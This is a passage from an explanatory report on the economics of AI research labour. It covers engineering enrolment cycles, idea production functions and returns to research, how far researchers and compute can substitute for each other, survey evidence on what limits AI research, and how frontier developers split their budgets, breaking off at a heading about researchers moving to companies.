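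In *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market*, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain how shortages of engineers recur. First, demand jumps, as it did when the United States founded its space agency, NASA, in 1958. Universities need about four years to train more engineers, so employers compete for the existing ones and salaries rise. The high salaries attract a large class of students, who all graduate together. Salaries then fall, fewer people enrol, and another shortage follows four years later.

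An invented market for machine-learning engineers shows how the numbers work. Suppose 100,000 engineers earn $100,000 each, and then a surge of investment raises what employers will pay by $30,000. With L for the number of engineers in thousands and W for their salary in thousands of dollars, let demand be

W = 230 − L

and let supply four years later be

L = 50 + 0.5 × W(seen),

where W(seen) is the salary that students saw when they chose their degree. Each result then feeds into the next round.

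| Years after the surge | Engineers | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $130,000 |
| 4 | 115,000 | $115,000 |
| 8 | 107,500 | $122,500 |
| 12 | 111,250 | $118,750 |

The market converges on 110,000 engineers earning $120,000 each. The first class overshoots by 5,000 because students expected the $130,000 salary they saw, and each later error is half the size of the one before. The swings would be larger if students reacted more strongly to salaries. If supply were L = W(seen), the number of engineers would alternate between 100,000 and 130,000 forever.

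Real students seem to respond more strongly to pay than either version assumes. In *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, Freeman reviews estimates and finds that 1% higher pay in a profession raises the supply of people to it by about 2% to 3%. In the example, it raises supply by only 0.5% at the starting point. With a response of 2% to 3%, the example would predict ever wider swings, which is implausible. This is partly because the example lets one class of students reset the size of the whole workforce, when most engineers in any year graduated long before.

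Workers who enter the field by other routes also dampen the cycle. Kuehn and Salzman attribute engineering's cycles to its long, tightly prescribed training and to firms' difficulty finding substitutes for engineers. Machine learning is easier to enter because physicists and mathematicians can retrain. Skilled immigrants can further shorten the delay before new workers arrive, from four years to about one according to the National Academies. Both routes should make swings in AI smaller than those in Freeman's model, provided governments keep issuing visas.

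### Do students look ahead?

The cobweb depends on students assuming that today's salaries will last. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fitted the American data reasonably well. In their model, people decide whether to enter engineering based on the pay they expect over their careers, with distant earnings counting for less, and on the appeal of other professions. A student who sees crowded first-year classes expects more competition at graduation and is less likely to enrol, which prevents some of the overshoot.

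According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, an earlier version of Ryoo and Rosen's paper tried several assumptions about whether students look only at current wages, as in the cobweb, or at past wages, future wages or a mixture of past and future. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students look ahead and that supply therefore swings less than the cobweb predicts. In the invented market, students with perfect foresight would expect $120,000, and 110,000 people would become engineers, with no overshoot. If students expected $125,000, halfway between the current salary and the eventual one, 112,500 people would become engineers, and the overshoot would be half as large as in the cobweb.

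Ryoo and Rosen also found that students respond to economic prospects, which was Freeman's main point, but they disagree with him about how students form expectations. In a 1988 thesis, Syverson extended a version of Freeman's model past the end of Freeman's data, to 1986, and found that it followed engineering enrolment accurately, with research spending and relative starting salaries among the important factors. But a good fit to past enrolment can't fully settle how students form expectations.

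Forecasting is also harder for doctoral students because they must look further ahead. At the workshop where Ryoo and Rosen presented their work, other participants pointed out that turning points in demand show up in the data only years later. Research grants can also create places for doctoral students when few employers want the graduates. Students may overestimate their own chances of a great discovery or a permanent post, and enter even when typical pay is poor. Someone who began a doctorate in 2026 would have to guess what AI researchers will earn in the early 2030s, when AI may do part of the job.

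Ryoo and Rosen also concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they can predict the market better than the people in it. This need not conflict with the Danish model discussed earlier, in which education subsidies eventually raised growth more than R&D subsidies did, because the two arguments concern different benefits. Researchers' ideas can help other people without raising the researchers' own pay, so a country might gain from training more researchers even if students forecast their salaries perfectly.

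If the current slump is a reaction to the poor job market for recent graduates, as in the cobweb model, the small classes that entered in 2025 could graduate into a shortage around 2029. If students have instead correctly foreseen that AI will do most junior programming by then, there will be no shortage. The timing slightly favours the first explanation. American computer science was still expanding in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and new enrolments fell only when graduates were already struggling to find work. But students may have needed time to learn what AI could do.

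### Stated reasons and actual choices

Gallup's 16% is based on the reasons students gave, which may not be the real ones. Many students change major because of grades or boredom, and someone who leaves computing after failing a mathematics course may prefer to blame AI. Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors* cites a higher figure, from a vaguer question. In that survey, by the company Superhuman, 22% had changed major or concentration because of worries about the job market, which need not have involved AI.

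*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried* (2025), a study across several institutions, found, however, that generative AI had minimal influence on high school students' choice to study computing. This finding and Gallup's figure could both be accurate, because college students have already seen older friends look for jobs. But the number of new students depends on choices made before or at entry, so the high school result is a reason to doubt that AI anxiety explains most of the fall.

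Students are more likely to blame a weak economy than AI for the poor job market. King's told them that British entry-level vacancies had fallen by about a third since 2022 and asked for the main cause. Only 19% chose AI, while 25% chose a weak economy. If students avoid computing because hiring is poor, enrolment could recover with the economy even as AI improves.

To measure whether beliefs about AI change what students study, researchers would need to compare the choices of similar students who hold different beliefs. They could, for instance, give randomly chosen applicants accurate information about AI and employment, then record which subjects they and the other applicants enter. None of these surveys made such a comparison, and most questioned each student only once. Engineering students have historically responded strongly to career prospects, so AI could plausibly affect enrolment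 through pay and hiring. The only evidence so far that beliefs about AGI or extinction affect what people study comes from individual cases.

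## Do more researchers make AI progress faster?

More researchers almost certainly speed up AI progress somewhat, but estimates of how much are weak. Economists study this with an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of discovery to research effort and existing knowledge. The simplest version measures research effort only by the number of researchers, so it omits compute, which AI research needs in large amounts. It still explains why doubling the number of researchers may not double progress, and why a field may need more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

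### An equation with people only

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and apply it to AI. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and with compute left out, the equation is

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × L^λ.

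L is the number of researchers and A is the quality of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure A by how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall productivity of research.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well people work in parallel. If λ = 1, doubling L doubles the rate of improvement, but if λ = 0.5, it multiplies the rate by only 1.41, the square root of 2. One reason for this parallelisation penalty is that separate teams often try the same idea.

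The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ = 0, the same researchers add the same amount to A every year, however good algorithms already are. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. At φ = 1, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. Above 1, the percentage growth rate rises even if nobody joins the field.

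If φ is below 1, steady percentage growth requires a growing workforce. Suppose that φ = 0, A = 100 and researchers add 10 a year. A grows by 10% in the first year, but by only 5% a year once it has reached 200. To restore 10% growth, researchers would have to add 20 a year, which at λ = 0.5 takes four times as many people. In general, if the number of researchers grows at rate n, growth in A settles at

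λn / (1 − φ).

With λ = 0.5, φ = 0 and n = 20%, A grows by 10% a year. The ratio λ/(1 − φ), here 0.5, is the return to research. It is the percentage by which A eventually rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%.

Now suppose that the workforce doubles overnight and then goes on growing by 20% a year. Growth in A jumps from 10% to about 14%, then drifts back towards 10%. The field ends up about three and a half years ahead, which is how long the workforce would otherwise have taken to double. The time saved equals this doubling time for any λ above 0 and any φ below 1, so a one-off wave of hiring saves less time in a field whose workforce is already growing fast. If the workforce doubles every year, for example, doubling it once more eventually saves one year.

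### Falling research productivity

Many theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio, which they called research productivity, fell in almost every case they studied.

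The study's best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the time of the study, keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds and at a similar rate for research on cancer and heart disease. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Economic growth stayed fairly steady while the number of researchers multiplied, which accounts for most of the fall.

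Research productivity can fall while the return to research stays high. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by about 6.8%, so the formula above gives a return of about 5. The same calculation gives only 0.27 for the whole American economy (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). Both figures assume that the researchers caused the growth.

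Erdil and colleagues checked that assumption for the whole economy, using Bloom and colleagues' data. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, but they could not rule out zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference (p = 0.13). Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so closely that 67 years of data contained about as much information on λ and φ separately as three independent observations, so the test could have missed even a large effect. The case that researchers drive growth therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the natural experiments with émigré chemists and new technical universities.

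### Estimates from software

Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, provides clearer evidence. As programmers improve it, it needs less computing power to play equally well, and public records show how many tests of proposed changes its developers run each day. Using data from 2013 to 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at about 0.39 and φ at about 0.52, which gives a return to research of about 0.8. With these values, doubling the number of tests speeds up improvement by about 31%. The effect of testing was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although developers may also have run more tests when progress looked promising.

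The Stockfish result is based on tests, which are experiments run on a computer, so it does not show what an additional programmer would contribute. For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who wrote research papers on each subject. The returns in the following table are median estimates.

| Area | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
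| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges are wide because each estimate uses a single figure for progress over the whole period. They would be wider if they allowed for errors in the model or in the choice of papers to count. The estimates of λ alone are even less precise. For computer vision, the range runs from 0.3 to 6.0, so doubling the number of researchers might raise the rate of improvement by about a fifth or multiply it many times over. Despite this uncertainty, forecasters use these numbers in models such as *GATE* (2025), which estimates the economic effects of AI automation and takes its software return of 1.25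 from this work.

### Estimates from AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research in AI at about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including compute, both triple every year. Total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. With people as the only input, the return would be 1.6 if staff doubled each year and 1 if it tripled.

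The rate of algorithmic progress is just as uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, the return would be 2.1 if staff tripled and 3.3 if staff doubled. Some estimates that seem to agree measure different things. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three estimates that all imply that costs halve every six to eight months, and notes that two are for training models and the third is for running them.

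The choice of which researchers to count matters even more. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field a narrow count, such as the staff of leading projects, can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. With a broad count, if the number of AI researchers worldwide grew as fast as the number of AI publications, by almost 9% a year, and all of them contributed to the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the return to research would be nearly 13. The right count depends on how much frontier developers rely on outside ideas, which neither count measures.

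Dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of research effort is also a crude method. It works only when both have been growing steadily for some time. For Stockfish, it gave a return of 2.4, about three times the more careful estimate.

### Where algorithmic progress came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify which inventions made language models more efficient. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with individual components replaced by older versions, and measured how much more compute each model needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute by less than half.

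Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains, because their effects partly overlapped. Such overlap is another reason λ may be below 1. Two teams can each find a real improvement, but a company that adopts both gains less than their separate results would suggest.

Two other changes had benefits that grew with the size of the training run. One was the move from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was "Chinchilla" scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The two changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which allows successive gains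 to be added.

If this is right, measured algorithmic efficiency can rise without any new ideas, because companies train larger models with the same methods. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same refinement, mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers of the same size. Anyone who used the first figure to calculate the return to research would credit researchers with gains that came from larger budgets.

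The 88% figure depends on extrapolating from LSTM experiments to 2023 models that used about 100,000 times more compute. Epoch AI considers scale an important part of the explanation but gives at least as much weight to better training data. Its post notes that larger training runs cannot explain the preceding year's improvement in AI capabilities, because training compute did not grow much.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better models with the gains from better data. The models were GPT-2, released in 2019, and the more recent OLMo-2. The datasets were a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit and a 2025 collection that uses a trained program to select useful text. Data made the larger difference in their small-scale experiment, but they call the conclusion that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from data engineering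 a "naive interpretation". If data did matter most, many of the people behind recent progress collected, filtered or wrote training material, often at outside suppliers, and a count of algorithm researchers would miss them.

### A few people or many?

Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, and 22 wrote the 2022 paper on Chinchilla scaling. The importance of these advances suggests that a few people can matter a great deal, although author lists exaggerate how concentrated the work was. Both teams built on earlier research, and other people might have made the same discoveries a few years later. Gundlach and colleagues also note that the machine-learning community took many years to work out how best to scale Transformers.

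Even if major discoveries are rare, more researchers may bring them sooner. Suppose each researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of making a discovery as important as the Transformer. A field of 100 people would take ten years on average to make one, and a field of 200 would take five. But if only ten exceptional people in the field could make such a discovery, adding 100 ordinary researchers would not bring it sooner.

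Differences in ability can also make λ look lower than it is. Suppose a laboratory has ten star researchers who each produce ten units of progress a year and 90 others who each produce one, for a total of 190. If it hires 100 more researchers who each produce one unit, its headcount doubles but its output rises only 53%, to 290. An economist who measured research effort by headcount alone would estimate a λ of about 0.6 and conclude that the researchers were hindering each other. In fact λ is 1 in this example, and the new recruits are less productive than the average. Losing the ten stars would cut the original headcount by 10% but output by more than half.

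The same problem affects the evidence that research productivity is falling. Bloom and colleagues tried to adjust for researchers' ability by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Erdil and colleagues, argue that this may not be enough because an additional researcher can be less productive than the average one, as happened when Denmark trained more doctoral students. Part of the apparent fall may therefore have occurred because the added researchers were less productive, rather than because ideas became harder to find.

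None of the estimates for AI separates star researchers from the rest. Whitfill and Wu assume all labour is of equal quality, and their employee counts include operations and product staff. If star researchers in AI draw others into their fields, as the émigré chemists did, much of their influence would appear in a headcount-based estimate as the effect of the people who followed them.

### Compute grew at the same time

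The number of people working in AI grew at the same time as compute increased enormously, so their effects on progress are hard to separate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. At those rates, a model in which all the progress comes from people fits exactly as well as one in which it all comes from compute. More years of data with the same growth rates would not help. Researchers would need periods in which staff and compute grew at different rates, ideally for reasons unrelated to how promising AI looked.

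In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) model output using both the number of people, with a weight of 0.8, and computing power, with a weight of 0.2. With these weights, 10% more people would raise output by about 8%, and 10% more computing power by about 2%. They based the weights on the share of income that American research organisations spend on payroll, rather than on measurements of AI progress. This assumes that organisations pay for each input according to what it contributes.

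The model of Douglas and Verstyuk fits the long-run growth in AI papers and patents fairly well, but that fit does little to confirm the large weight on people. They report that computing power doubled about every two years while papers and patents doubled about every ten. With a weight of 0.2 on computing power, its growth would produce a doubling every ten years even if the number of researchers had not changed. The payroll method also gives different weights for different organisations. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If the right weight on people were one third, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 26%, compared with 74% at a weight of 0.8.

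Whitfill and Wu used changes in wages and compute prices at four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They had only 27 yearly observations, and two reasonable versions of their model produced opposite results. They lacked direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute.

AI companies themselves could separate the effects of researchers and compute much better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen numbers of people and amounts of compute, then comparing their results. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

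## Is AI research limited more by people or by computing power?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, seem to be limited more by computing power than by people. In a large 2022 survey, most other AI researchers seemed to be limited more by people. It is less clear how far hiring more researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The two opposite results from Whitfill and Wu, mentioned in the previous section, are estimates of σ for frontier developers.

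### Substitutes and complements

Researchers and compute can partly replace each other. A team with little compute can think longer about which experiments to run and test its ideas on small models, while a team with plenty can try hundreds of variants and skip some of that thinking. If it is easy to replace one input with the other, they are substitutes, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. But if every idea needs a large training run to test it, adding researchers mostly makes everyone wait longer for chips. In that case people and compute are complements, and σ is below 1.

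Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort, F, in which K is research compute and L is the number of researchers:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight on compute, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Doubling both inputs doubles F for any value of σ. F replaces the number of researchers in the previous section's equation, so the parallelisation penalty λ and the effect of past discoveries φ still apply.

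Suppose the weights are equal and K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1. Then L doubles while K stays the same. If σ = 2.58, ρ is about 0.61, and 2 to the power of 0.61 is 1.53. The average of 1 and 1.53 is about 1.26, and raising this to the power of 1/0.61 gives 1.47, so effort rises by 47%. If σ = 0.2, ρ is −4, and the same steps give a rise of only 17%. With σ = 0.2, L^−4 shrinks towards zero as L keeps growing, and effort approaches a ceiling 19% above its starting value. The table gives research effort, as a multiple of its starting value, for several changes in the number of researchers.

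| σ | Half as many | Twice as many | Ten times as many | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 4.6 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.9 | about 300 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

A σ slightly below 1 makes little practical difference. At 0.89, there is a limit to what adding researchers can achieve without more compute, but no company could hire enough people to get near it. Compute becomes a serious bottleneck only when σ is well below 1.

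When researchers and chips are strong complements, losing staff also does more damage. At σ = 0.2, doubling the number of researchers adds 17%, while losing half removes 41%, because the people who remain cannot make good use of all the chips. A company might therefore gain little from hiring and still have good reason to pay a lot to keep its staff.

σ matters mostly for large changes, such as a company doubling its staff or a government cutting off much of the supply of chips. The effect of adding one researcher depends mainly on the weights. In this example, increasing the number of researchers by 1% raises effort by about 0.5% at every value of σ in the table.

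### Two answers from the same companies

The 27 yearly observations behind Whitfill and Wu's estimates come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimates rest on the assumption that a company does its research as cheaply as it can. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a company will use more compute per employee, and the size of its response reveals σ:

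ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, the company doubles its compute per employee, and the split of its budget stays the same. If σ is 2.58, it uses six times as much compute per employee, and if σ is 0.2, only 15% more.

In the first version, K is the amount of research compute, and σ comes out at 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. In the second, K is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models that researchers could run, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute the company used for training. Here σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

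The same history can produce both results, as in this invented example. Over several years, a company's wages stay the same while the price of computing falls to a tenth. It uses 1,000 times as much compute to train its models, expands its research compute by the same factor, and employs ten times as many people. Compute per employee therefore rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2.

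If we instead count full-size experiments, the company can run only as many as before, and with ten times as many employees, that is a tenth as many per employee. Each experiment uses 1,000 times as much compute, and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much, so an experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per employee fell only tenfold, which makes σ 0.5.

Something similar happened at the four real companies. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet people's share of spending fell, as if the companies were replacing people with compute. But their training runs also grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that people could not replace those experiments.

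Only the finding of strong complements held up in every check that Whitfill and Wu ran. The first version, which had pointed to strong substitutes, gave a σ of 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, too imprecise to distinguish from 1, and 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes.

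Whitfill and Wu also tried to account for a third factor that could raise both wages and compute per employee. If researchers become better at using compute, a company may pay them more and give each of them more chips, without the higher pay causing it to buy the chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore predicted what each company had to pay from local wages for skilled workers, which one company's research methods should hardly affect. The new estimates, 2.77 and 0.13, were almost the same as before.

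One of Whitfill and Wu's arguments favours the second version. If the first were correct, they reason, accounting for training compute should not change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate enormously. This test is weaker than it looks, because they set research compute at one-third of training compute throughout. Adding training compute to the equation therefore puts almost the same number on both sides, which could change σ whichever version was right.

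### The assumed ratio

The one-third figure came from a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimates of σ would not change if the true fraction had been one-half or two-thirds throughout, because a constant error cancels out. But if the fraction changed over time, the first version would give the wrong growth rate for compute per employee.

The second version depends even more on this assumption. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company has enough research compute for exactly a third of a full-size training run every year. Experiments per employee then vary only because headcount varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.

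More recent accounts suggest that it does change. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on financial documents that the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. Before a company trains the model it will release, it spends compute on experiments of various sizes, artificial training data and models that it never releases. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 also went to research and experiments. This estimate seems to conflict with the figure of one-third, although the news report may have counted trial runs and unreleased models as training.

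The size of the final training run can also change without a matching change in research compute. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to this trend. Companies continued to build data centres, so their compute grew relative to the size of their training runs. GPT-5 appeared in 2025, after Whitfill and Wu's data end, so it can't be used to correct their estimates, but it shows that a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute is a poor assumption for later years.

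### Do useful experiments have to be large?

The choice between the two versions depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unclear. If a test on a small model always predicted the result in a large one, companies could scale up their models while keeping their experiments small, and researchers would rarely have to wait for compute.

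Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second version as a number, x, that measures the benefit of learning from smaller experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough research compute for ten full-size training runs a year. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 10,000 of them. But if its next model needs ten times as much compute and the experiments have to grow in proportion, the same research compute is enough for only 1,000. The laboratory could still run 10,000 if its researchers learned to draw the same conclusions from experiments a ten-thousandth of full size.

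So skilled people may be able to save compute by making x larger. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed and all researchers as equally able, so their estimates cannot isolate this effect. Even if an average extra recruit added little, a person with unusually good judgement about which small results will carry over to large models could be worth more than several people who can only test ideas at full size.

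The history of language models suggests that small experiments can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling grew with the size of the training run, so a laboratory that tested either idea only on a small model would have underestimated its benefit. They were nevertheless able to detect this growth using small experiments, though only much larger ones could confirm their extrapolations.

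Other evidence comes from researchers who repeated industry's results at lower cost. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) cites several such cases, including a paper on training BERT, a language model from Google, on a university budget. But repeating a result cheaply is easier once someone has shown that it is possible, and the first team also has to pay for the approaches that failed. These cases therefore show that using a discovery sometimes doesn't require large amounts of compute, but they are weaker evidence about what it takes to make one.

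### What researchers said in 2022

Gelles and colleagues' own evidence comes from a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET ran the main survey in June and July 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online collection of the survey's materials, lists two publications based on it. The first, a 2023 report titled *The Main Resource is the Human*, sampled more than four hundred AI researchers, according to CSET. The second, the 2024 paper by Gelles and colleagues, used 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Because both draw on the same survey, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

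The respondents worked in the United States. CSET found 27,172 of its contacts through papers in leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 people in industry from LinkedIn. Of these, 533 took part, or less than 2%. Among those who finished the survey, 67% worked in universities, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

In a survey, 90% of researchers rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the previous five years. Only 52% gave the same rating to large amounts of compute, and 51% to unique data. These results may exaggerate the shortage of people, since almost any project needs skill and researchers have a reason to value their own. A project can also depend heavily on talent without needing a larger team.

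The questions about choices are more informative. 52% of respondents said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers if the budget for their current or latest project doubled. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents also said they rejected or abandoned projects more often because they had too few researchers than because they had too little compute.

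Compute mattered more once researchers had begun a project. About 76% had at least sometimes revised their plans over the previous two years because they lacked compute, and compute and staff did not differ significantly as reasons for revision. A shortage of people seems to have stopped projects more often than a shortage of compute, which often made them smaller or different.

The respondents ranked compute above researchers as a driver of the whole field's past progress, the reverse of their ranking for single projects. For the previous decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress, compared with 32% for more researchers. For the next decade, the figures were 40% and 35%, and better algorithms came first with 53%. These answers are compatible with those about single projects, because a few very large projects may account for much of the field's progress even though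 most researchers work on small ones.

### Why frontier developers differ

CSET found that researchers who used more compute worried more about having enough of it in future and more often chose it as their first priority for extra money. Gelles and colleagues concluded that compute constrained progress towards more general models, but that this affected only a small minority of researchers. In an opinion article about the 2023 report, its lead author, Musser (2023), called large language models "important but anomalous" within AI. Since then, such models have become the main products of frontier developers, so what was an exception in 2022 now matters far more to the pace of AI.

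Researchers' choice of subject also explains why so few complained about compute. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggest that academics without much compute had already chosen projects that did not need it. One respondent described deliberately avoiding projects that a lack of compute would block. A researcher who studies small models because she lacks the compute to train large ones may truthfully report that compute does not limit her current work.

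Even the respondents from industry probably included few people who trained frontier models. For their most compute-intensive projects, they reported about as many hours on graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculations, as academics did. If many of them had trained the largest models, their totals should have been far higher. The comparison is imperfect because academics may have used slower chips.

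### How developers divide their budgets

AI companies' spending gives more recent evidence about frontier developers. Epoch AI collected figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, including pay in shares. The 2026 figures come from documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates Anthropic's spending on R&D compute, and TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) gives its staff costs. The last column shows staff costs as a share of combined spending on staff and R&D compute.

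| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $48m | 25% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $72m | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | at most $2.9bn | at most 41% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least $5.9bn | $3.1bn | at most 34% |

The Anthropic figures for 2025 are the least certain because they rest on press reports of the company's projections and combine staff with other costs. In every row, staff includes people who do no research, such as salespeople, so researchers' share must be lower than the staff share.

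Most other industries spend a far larger share of their research money on people than AI does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data in which labour makes up about 70% of R&D spending.

Douglas and Verstyuk's payroll method, described earlier, uses staff's share of research spending to estimate how much extra staff would add. If staff account for 30% of spending, then 10% more staff with the same compute raises research effort by about 3%. At 70%, the typical share elsewhere, it would raise effort by about 7%. For larger changes, the estimate also depends on σ. With a starting share of 30%, doubling the staff would raise effort by about 27% if σ is 2.58, but by only 9% if σ is 0.2.

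These calculations may overstate the effect of hiring, because they assume that companies can buy as much compute as they want at the market price. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it could serve. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it cannot quickly correct a shortage. Research and customers also use the same chips. An extra chip may therefore be worth more to the company than it costs. If so, compute has a larger effect on research than its share of spending implies.

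The share of spending on staff also depends on the value of company stock. TechRadar reports that an estimated $1.1bn of Anthropic's $1.7bn in staff costs in the third quarter of 2026 was stock-based pay. A higher share price can make staff look like a larger part of the research budget even if the number of researchers stays the same.

Some of what companies call research compute may do work that people would otherwise do. Tom's Hardware groups Anthropic's internal use of its AI model, Claude, with training and research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models compute that runs AI systems in place of human researchers. It leaves out compute for experiments, which it notes could be a strong complement to research labour. A company might use some chips to replace researchers and need others to run its researchers' experiments. A single value of σ for all compute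 would mix these two effects.

Compute budgets have continued to grow faster than workforces. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier, while its headcount grew by about 170% over the year to September. Its compute spending per employee therefore rose by roughly 60%. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50bn on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

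These figures include customers' use of the models as well as research, but Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's R&D compute alone grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This growth is consistent with either of Whitfill and Wu's versions. Anthropic may be buying more compute per employee because compute can replace people, or because each researcher's experiments have become larger. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many experiments the company ran and how large they were, not just how much it spent.

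## What changes when researchers leave universities for companies?

AI researchers who move from universities to companies publish far fewer papers and file more patents. Their departure also seems to make later students at their universities slightly less likely to found AI start-ups. The effect on the pace of AI is less clear, because researchers may achieve more with a company's computing power, but other people can build on less of what they discover.

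### First jobs

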